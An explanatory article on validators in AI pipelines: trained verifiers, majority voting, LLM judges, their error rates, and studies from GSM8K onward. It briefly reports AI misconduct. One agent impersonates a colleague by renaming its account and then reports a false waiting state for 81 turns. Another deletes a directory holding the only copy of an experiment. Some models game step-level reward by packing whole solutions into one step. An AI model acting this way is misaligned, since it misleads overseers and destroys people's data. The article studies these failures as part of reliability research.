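# Verifiers, majority voting and language-model judges as validation steps in AI agent pipelines

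## What a validation step does and how its errors are counted

A validation step checks an AI system's output before a person or another program relies on it. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Developers therefore add a second component to check the model's output: a trained scoring model, a vote among several answers, another language model acting as judge, or an ordinary program such as a test suite. Any such component is called a validator, and the model or agent whose output it checks is called the generator.

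Validators take computing time, and they accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. Whether adding one makes a system more reliable depends on how often it makes each mistake and on what the system does with its verdict.

### Agents, samples and early errors

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In the common design, ReAct, which is the starting point for *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), the model writes a thought, issues an action, such as a search or a file edit, and receives an observation, the tool's result. The harness, the program around the model, runs the tool calls and adds each result to the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or a budget runs out. The record of these steps is called the trajectory. A pipeline may pass one agent's result to the next, or it may be more rigid. Anthropic's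 *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model calls. Both agents and workflows can contain validation steps.

Many checks need several attempts at the same task, which the system produces by sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the system always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give much the same text. Above zero, repeated runs can give different solutions, which serve as candidates. *Trust but Verify!* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of verification methods, lists varying the temperature among the usual ways to get a diverse set. Models also commonly write out their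 reasoning step by step before answering (chain of thought), so a validator can inspect the reasoning as well as the answer.

Checking matters more in long tasks. If a task has N necessary steps, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, all of them are right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, this falls below one half at 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). The paper offers this only as a baseline, because an agent can notice a mistake and recover, and because steps are not independent. That dependence can make errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models err more when their context contains their own earlier errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, stays in the agent's working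 state and later steps reuse it as if it were correct, which makes the final output internally consistent but wrong.

Wang and colleagues describe one such run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Checking who had received the message could have stopped the run before those 81 turns, while a check at the end could only have found that the repository was missing.

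### Four jobs for a validator

In best-of-N selection, or reranking, the system produces N candidates, the validator scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The scores only need to rank correct candidates above incorrect ones. The weakness of this method is that the system always submits a candidate, even when all of them are wrong.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several solutions from one model and returns the most frequent final answer, without anyone reading the solutions. It suits tasks that end in a number or a multiple-choice letter. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* that it has limited use where answers are not discrete. Two correct programs, for example, seldom match character for character, so there is nothing obvious to count.

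A gate checks outputs one at a time and accepts or rejects each against a criterion. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this from ranking because a gate can reject every output. A rejection must also lead to a further step, such as a new attempt, a referral to a person or a refusal to answer. Afoud and Wu add that the controlling program must enforce the verdict instead of passing it to the generator as advice. They also require a finite number of retries, so that every run ends in either an accepted answer or an abstention that names the failed check.

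The fourth job is criticism. A critic writes down what is wrong with an output, and the generator or another model uses the comments to repair it. Willison lists this loop as "evaluator-optimizer" in *Building effective agents*, a summary of Anthropic's design patterns. Repair can turn a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue) or a right answer into a wrong one (a regression), and it raises accuracy only when the rescues outnumber the regressions.

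The same component can often do more than one of these jobs. A model that grades solutions from 0 to 1 is a ranker if the system picks the solution with the highest grade, and a gate if the system accepts every solution graded above a threshold such as 0.8.

### Before an action, after a step, or at the end

A check before an action inspects a proposed tool call. Only a check at this point can prevent effects that can't be undone, such as sending a message. Plain code does much of this checking by testing whether the call has the right format and whether the agent has permission to make it. Wang and colleagues stress that format, permission and reversibility are separate guarantees. A well-formed, authorised payment can still go to the wrong person. They also warn that a verdict may no longer hold if what was checked changes before the action.

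After a step, the validator can compare the result with the step's purpose. Afoud and Wu borrow a three-level scheme for this from software testing. The first check compares a single observation with the step that requested it, the second compares the assembled intermediate results with the plan, and the third compares the final answer with the original request. The level at which a check fails indicates which part of the work to redo.

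Research on selection most often places checks at the end, where they can examine the trajectory or the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory, which is the record of the run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A validator that scores only the record must infer the outcome from what the agent wrote down. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to scoring methods in general.

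Checking only the outcome has the opposite defect, because it can pass a run in which the agent did damage. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark counted the run as solved, even though the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

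### What each kind of validator can detect

*Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes asking where any check's ground truth comes from and what its verdict guarantees. The answers differ a good deal among commonly used validators. Developers train outcome verifiers on whether final answers are right, and process verifiers on whether individual steps are right.

| Validator | What it receives | Question it answers | What it cannot detect |
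|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | The task and a finished candidate | How likely is the final answer to be right? | Which step went wrong |
| Process verifier | The task and the written steps so far | Is this step right? | Errors that leave no mark in the written steps |
| Vote | The final answers of several samples | Which answer is most frequent? | An error that most samples share |
| LLM judge | The task, one or more outputs, grading instructions | Does this output meet the criteria, or which output is better? | Facts missing from its prompt, such as the real contents of a database |
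| Critic | The task and one output | What is wrong here? | Faults outside the text it reads, or beyond its own competence |
| Tests | A program they can run | Does it behave as expected in these cases? | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | Does every step follow by the rules? | Whether the formal statement captures the intended problem |

Stroebl and colleagues treat only the proof checker as an oracle, meaning a validator that never accepts a wrong output. Unit tests and LLM judges both accept some wrong outputs. Code-based checks are cheap to run and reproducible, but Anthropic calls them brittle because they can fail a valid output that does not match the expected pattern. Model-based checks can handle free-form text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Reproducible verdicts can still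 be wrong, because a deterministic check, as Afoud and Wu put it, passes anything that is wrong in a way its rule does not express.

Software engineer Christopher Meiklejohn argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, a check catches more when it examines the work in a different form. Running the code or looking at a screenshot of the page it draws gives a validator more information than rereading the code does. That seems right, but Sun and colleagues concede that even a validator that inspects the delivered files directly can reach a wrong verdict because of an overlooked requirement or a poorly chosen test.

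### Two error rates and a table of 100 outputs

A gate can reject a right output or accept a wrong one, so describing its errors takes two rates. The true-accept rate, often called the true positive rate, is the share of right outputs that the gate accepts. The false-accept rate, often called the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

Suppose a generator produces one output for each of 100 tasks, and 70 of the outputs are right. The gate has a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 20%.

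| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 outputs accepted, 63 are right. That is 91%, against 70% with no gate. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of outputs that are right to begin with, β the true-accept rate and α the false-accept rate, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

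r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by β/α. Here that ratio is 4.5, so odds of 70 to 30 become 63 to 6. If the two rates are equal, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged, however many outputs the gate rejects.

The right-hand column shows the drawback of this gain. Without the gate, users get 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. With it, they get 63 right, 6 wrong, and no answer on 31 tasks. A bank would probably prefer to have the gate, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would give the gated pipeline a lower score. The pipeline can also try again after each rejection. If every new attempt has the same 70% chance of being right, the pipeline needs an average of about 1.45 attempts per task to answer everything, but the share of right answers stays at 91%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for success under repeated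 sampling in which this share is the precision ceiling.

The same gate produces a different mix of errors when the generator is stronger. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are right. The gate accepts 855 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and it rejects 95 right and 40 wrong. Almost 99% of accepted outputs are now right, up from 95% before the gate, but about 70% of rejections are mistakes. If a pipeline repaired every rejected output, most of those repairs would be unnecessary.

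A validator's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches errors. On the same 1,000 outputs, a validator that accepts everything is right 95% of the time but has a false-accept rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a validator accepts the worker's actual errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, also calls for this measurement, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching the ones its own generator tends to make, particularly when the two are related models.

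A second gate helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the table, six wrong outputs passed the gate. A second gate with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would pass about one of those six, and would also reject about six more correct outputs. If the second gate uses the same evidence and tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it may pass all six wrong outputs.

### Coverage and single-attempt accuracy

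Ranking and voting start from a set of candidates, so it matters what the set contains. Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks solved with one candidate and no selection. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. For a task that the generator solves with probability p on each independent attempt, coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a generator has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. That figure holds for a whole benchmark only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the generator solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Single-attempt accuracy is still 30%, but coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, is just under 50% after five attempts and cannot exceed 50% with more.

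Coverage is the success rate a perfect selector would achieve. A real system submits one candidate, so Iyengar splits its success into two factors, the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the validator selects it if it does. Picking a candidate at random gives single-attempt accuracy on average. A useful ranker's accuracy is between that and coverage. A ranker that gives top scores to persuasive wrong answers can do worse than picking at random.

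Coverage can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Anthropic contrasts it with the probability that every attempt succeeds, which matters where customers expect reliable service every time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The 98% is useful to a customer only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt.

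## Trained verifiers for mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 a team at OpenAI trained a second model to pick out the successful attempt from a first model's solutions. They chose school mathematics, where one early mistake usually makes the answer wrong and a program can check the final number. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for this purpose, GSM8K. It has about 8,500 word problems written by people, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

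The language models of the time could not reliably solve the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that a model trained in the ordinary way on GSM8K would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

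### A generator, 100 samples and a second model

For the generator, the team fine-tuned, or trained further, a GPT-3 model on the worked solutions in GSM8K. They stopped after two epochs, or passes through the data, although the model's single-attempt accuracy was still rising. Longer training made the model overconfident and its samples too alike, which reduced coverage over 100 attempts. The team gave up some single-attempt accuracy so that the verifier would have a correct solution to choose on more problems.

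The generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. This gave about 750,000 labelled solutions without human grading. The verifier started as a copy of the generator, with a small addition that outputs the probability that a solution is right. It learned to output this probability after every token. Predicting from a partial solution is harder, and this version learned more slowly, but it ended up more accurate than one that scored only finished solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting after every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers to the training problems. Dropout, a standard technique against memorisation, brought the simpler version to similar accuracy.

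At test time, the system used best-of-N selection with 100 candidates per problem. One test problem was to calculate how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and two Bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. Without a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7 and answered 49. A verifier choosing among the same model's candidates selected the correct answer, 147.

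Over the whole test set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly beat the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. If compute is proportional to parameters times text processed, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much compute as writing one with the large model. Verification did not help when the training set was small.

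### Early signs of trouble

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. Since adding candidates cannot reduce coverage, the verifier's selections must have become less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The labels also marked a solution as correct if it reached the right number through bad reasoning, so the verifier learned to give such reasoning a high score.

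Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models separately, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The small verifier was probably not redoing the large model's mathematics. They suggest that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics to separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, the same heuristics may not work on a different generator or on harder problems.

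Part of the remedy was to let the candidates with the highest verifier scores vote and submit the final answer that most of them shared. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a wrong solution that fools the verifier can win only if others near the top reach the same answer.

### Why harder selection backfires

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline systematically using reward models, which learn from human choices between pairs of answers and can rank candidates as a verifier does. Measuring true quality at every stage would have required too many human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used a smaller model's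 scores to select the best of n answers and checked the gold model's score for the selected answer.

The gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the improvement over an unselected answer, and d measures how far selection moves the submitted answers from the generator's usual ones. The constant α measures the early benefit of selection, and β measures how quickly errors reduce it. R rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls. The researchers proposed this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held in a test with up to 60,000.

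The gain declines slowly past its peak because d grows slowly with the number of candidates. The value of d is about 1.9 for 100 candidates, 2.2 for 400 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the formula carried over to a verifier whose best point was 400 candidates, using 3,200 would take eight times as much computation and reduce the gain by only about 4% from its peak.

Two effects can make the top-scoring answer worse than its score suggests. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus random noise. The top scorer among many candidates is then likely to be both good and lucky, and if noise and quality vary equally, only half of its apparent advantage is real. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of noise makes the gain from selection smaller than it appears but never makes selection harmful, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. The second effect can lower true quality. Selecting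 from very many candidates finds unusual answers, unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the patterns the model learned no longer hold for them. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. The researchers think this second effect causes most of the decline in true quality.

Selection gave better results with larger reward models and with more training data. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d. These experiments used general instructions, not mathematics, and the gold model was related to the models it was checking, so the constants should not be applied to other systems. The explanation still fits what Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

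### Checking each step

Better labels could address the problem of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly found six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. The answer is right, so a label based on the final answer would mark the whole solution as correct.

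*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared outcome verifiers with process verifiers. Human annotators read model solutions and marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the annotations included 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. The process verifier learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution was still correct.

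With 96 candidates per problem, plain majority voting gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of GSM8K problems. The outcome verifier cut this to 14.8% and the process verifier to 14.1%. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found faulty steps in 11.4% of those chosen by voting, 4.4% of those chosen with the outcome verifier and 3.5% of those chosen with the process verifier. The last two figures are too uncertain to show a difference between the verifiers.

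Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome verifier was surprisingly good at avoiding bad steps, though it had been trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer in order to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

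With both verifiers, the system chose an answer by weighted voting. It added up the verifier's probabilities for all candidates that reached the same final answer and submitted the answer with the largest total. Three candidates with the same answer and scores of 0.3 each would beat a single candidate with a score of 0.8. Weighted voting lowered the error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring candidate.

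The process verifier was more impressive when used to decide whether to answer at all. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, and when it declined 50%, the error was 1.5%. A low score was evidently a good sign that the answer was wrong, even when the verifier had no better answer to choose.

### 800,000 human labels

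In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They used versions of GPT-4 and the MATH dataset of competition problems. People labelled each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

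Most model-written solutions contain either no mistake or an obvious one, and labelling these does little to improve a verifier. The researchers therefore mainly gave human labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current process verifier, which must have scored at least one step wrongly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that one label on solutions selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

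To rank candidate solutions, a process verifier must combine each solution's step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Twenty steps at 99% give a solution score of 82%, and a single step at 10% caps the score at 10%. Multiplying slightly penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, but it made little difference to accuracy, with 77.6% of the test problems solved, compared with 78.2% using the product.

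The process verifier scored 78.2% by selecting among 1,860 candidate solutions for each of 500 MATH problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, while the process verifier beat both by a margin that grew with the number of candidates. In one hand-picked trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded in about 0.1% of attempts, so only about two of the 1,860 candidates would have been correct. The process verifier ranked a correct one first, though majority voting would have had almost no chance of selecting it.

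The process verifier kept its advantage on recent science and mathematics exams that were not in the models' training data. With 100 candidates, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for voting. The outcome verifier did worse than voting on calculus, chemistry and physics, by 11 points in calculus, and came out ahead overall only because it did much better on the AMC mathematics competitions.

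The finding seems to contradict Uesato and colleagues, who saw almost no difference between verifiers trained on step labels and those trained on outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues think the number of step labels explains the difference in results. To test this, they used their large process verifier instead of human annotators to label solutions for training smaller verifiers. The small verifiers all learned from the same solutions, with only the labels differing. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, but a small set of them did about as well as a large set of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison the earlier study had made.

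The same experiment measured the effect of counting a solution as correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Some of the small verifiers learned from a single label per solution, with the large verifier marking a solution correct only if it judged every step correct. These verifiers did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. On the easiest fifth of MATH, the full-size outcome verifier got slightly worse as candidates were added, much as in 2021, while the process verifier did not.

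Process verifiers still make mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags then have the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls are the colour he received, so the answer is 1/3. A candidate solution overlooked the second ball and answered 1/6, and the verifier accepted the step.

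### Labels without annotators

Few groups could pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels automatically from final answers. After each step, a model called the completer writes eight continuations of the solution. A "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, while a "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

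Checking every step this way takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses binary search to find the first error. The method generates continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. Repeating this locates the error in a 16-step solution in about four rounds instead of 16. A verifier trained on 1.5 million labels collected this way, combined with weighted voting, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, though voting alone would have produced some of that gain.

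The table compares voting with the two kinds of verifier. The rows for Wang, Li and colleagues show results with automatic step labels and a 67-billion-parameter generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Study and test | Candidates | Voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | 96 | 77.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, GSM8K | 256 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
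| Lightman and colleagues, recent exams | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, MATH | 256 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

On school arithmetic, either kind of verifier clearly beats voting. On harder problems, the outcome verifier loses most of its advantage. The process verifier still beats voting, but by a much larger margin in the study with human labels than in the one with automatic labels. The two studies also used different generators and tests, so the table can't show that the labels caused the difference.

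There is good reason to doubt continuation labels, though, because they record whether a particular model can still reach the answer from a given point, not whether the last step was right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. If the model continuing the solution is strong, it may correct a wrong step, which then gets a positive label. The model may also fail after a correct step, which then gets a negative label.

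Both errors can be common. If the completer reaches the correct answer from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time, so the hard label will usually be wrong. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the correct step will be labeled wrong.

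In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained one verifier on 860,000 samples labelled automatically from continuations and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They tested both on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is high only if a verifier does well on both flawed and sound solutions. The verifier trained on human labels averaged 56.5, while the one trained on automatic labels averaged 40.1 despite having more than three times as much data. The verifier trained on automatic labels did better on GSM8K problems, scoring 74.0 against 68.2, but much worse on the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, scoring 19.4 against 50.7.

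In best-of-8 selection the order was reversed, with the verifier trained on automatic labels averaging 65.9% over seven benchmarks and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. Majority voting beat both at 66.2%, and coverage was 74.7%. Zhang and colleagues say the order reversed because best-of-8 counts a candidate as a success if its final answer is right, even when a step is wrong, so marking down the bad step cannot raise a verifier's score and may lower it. They also found that many process verifiers gave their lowest score to the last step unusually often, a sign that they had shifted towards grading the answer rather than the steps. A verifier that does well in best-of-N may therefore be poor at locating errors for another model to repair.

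Their remedy was to have a language model judge the steps as well, and to keep only the solutions where its judgment and the continuations placed the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on this data found errors far better than one trained on all the continuation labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead uses the verifier's own confidence to correct doubtful labels during training, and reports F1 gains of up to 27 points.

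Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* that getting reliable labels was still "a central bottleneck". They took labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. How strongly and steadily the model favours the chosen subnetworks correlates with whether a step is sound. Verifiers trained on this signal picked out the weakest step in a solution, and the generator rewrote the solution from there. Across five fairly small generators, this method beat the strongest rival process verifier by about 1.5 points on average.

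### Process verifiers on harder problems

The weakness on olympiad problems also appears with other labels. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared process-verifier scores with correctness on three datasets. On MATH problems, high scores mostly went to correct solutions. The match was worse on OlympiadBench and worst on DAPO-MATH, another hard collection, where many correct solutions got low scores. The scores are least dependable on hard problems, where best-of-N matters most because correct candidates are rare.

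It is also difficult to measure how good a verifier is, because labelling test solutions to the most advanced problems requires experts. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on recent open-ended problems, PhD-level mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of leading models' solutions.

Scores of this quality are even riskier as a training target, because a generator in training can keep changing until it finds outputs that the verifier scores highly. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models rewarded for the share of their steps judged correct. They learned to put an entire solution into a single step, which usually received the full reward. Agrawal and colleagues saw process scores rise during training while the rate of correct answers stayed flat. They train on final-answer checks whenever these separate good attempts from bad ones, and use the process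 verifier only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise treats learned step scores as a supplement to outcome checks.

### Guiding the search

A process verifier can score unfinished solutions, so it can guide step-level beam search. The generator proposes several next steps, the verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the system extends only the best few. This uses less computation on bad starts and more on promising ones. But if a good start gets a low score, the search discards it permanently, whereas best-of-N would have finished it.

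In 2022, Uesato and colleagues reported the first evidence on choosing among candidates after every step. They found that this raised the error by one to two points compared with ranking complete solutions.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with plain sampling as the number of solutions grew. With one complete solution, search guided by a process verifier beat plain sampling on GSM8K by over 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On the hardest level of MATH, it led by 2.5 points at one solution and trailed by 37.8 points at 32. When an outcome-trained verifier guided the search, 77% to 89% of failures involved a step at which the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the correct answer.

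Yu and colleagues' comparison favors plain sampling over search in one respect. They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 sampled solutions is correct. A real system would have to choose one of the 32, probably with the same imperfect verifier.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, made the fairer comparison by scoring only the submitted answer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter generator with Zhang and colleagues' improved process verifier on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Choosing among eight complete solutions by the score of the last step got 72.7% right. The best form of beam search got 71.9% and generated considerably more text, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Voting got 71.4% and coverage was 79.8%, so the verifier achieved only a small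 part of the gain over voting that a perfect selector would have.

The verifier's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, got only 46.0%. A form of Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the search methods across the problem sets. It ran each partial solution to its end and used only the scores of finished solutions.

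## Majority voting over samples, from 2022

Majority voting was the baseline in most of those comparisons, and the trained verifiers did not always beat it. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) as a simpler alternative to training a verifier. Majority voting uses only the generator, so a developer can add it to any model that can produce several solutions to the same question.

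### Forty solutions and a count

The prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning and finish with a sentence such as "The answer is 18". The system samples many solutions, and a small program reads the final answer from each. For m solutions with final answers a₁ to aₘ, the vote returns

argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise.

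In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang, Wei and colleagues expected such agreement to be common, because different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

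With 40 samples per question, voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single solution at temperature zero. The best earlier result, 55%, came from the smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned and paired with a trained verifier of its own size. Voting helped less on questions about everyday knowledge, raising accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 79.0% to 80.7%. It also did little for a weak generator, a 20-billion-parameter model whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the improvement.

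The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own solution. After a correction for length, this got 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain count, because the corrected probabilities were nearly the same for every solution. Another variant averaged the weights of the solutions behind each answer instead of adding them up, and it got only 22.1%. Averaging ignores how many solutions gave each answer, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

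### Agreement and truth

Majority voting can pick the correct answer even when most samples are wrong, if the errors are spread across several answers. Suppose each sample has a 0.4 probability of giving the correct answer and a 0.15 probability of giving each of four wrong answers. In a set of 40 samples, the correct answer gets 16 votes on average and each wrong answer gets six. The correct answer is the most frequent in well over 90% of such sets.

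Suppose the correct answer still has a probability of 0.4, but one wrong answer has 0.45. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote among 100 samples about 29%, and a vote among 1,000 about 4%. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong, even though coverage is practically 100%.

With only two possible answers, the turning point is one half. If each sample is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

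p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is the chance of three right votes plus the chance of exactly two. This turns 0.6 into 0.648 and 0.4 into 0.352. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would leave the average at exactly 50%.

Average accuracy can also rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 80% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and about 67% with five votes, because accuracy on the easy questions improves quickly. Accuracy on the hard questions falls more slowly, but by 101 votes the average is down to about 58%, and it approaches 50% with more votes. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports such curves in experiments. On multiple-choice physics questions, for example, extra votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on difficult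 ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet stated conditions under which the probability that a majority is right increases as voters are added, approaching 1. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these conditions: there are exactly two options, every voter picks one, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently.

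The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a version by List and Goodin (2001) that extends the result from two options to any finite number. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, which is why an answer with a probability of 0.4 can win reliably.

Samples from one model meet some of these conditions unusually well. For a fixed question and prompt, they are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be correct and none influences another. But the competence condition fails on questions where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one.

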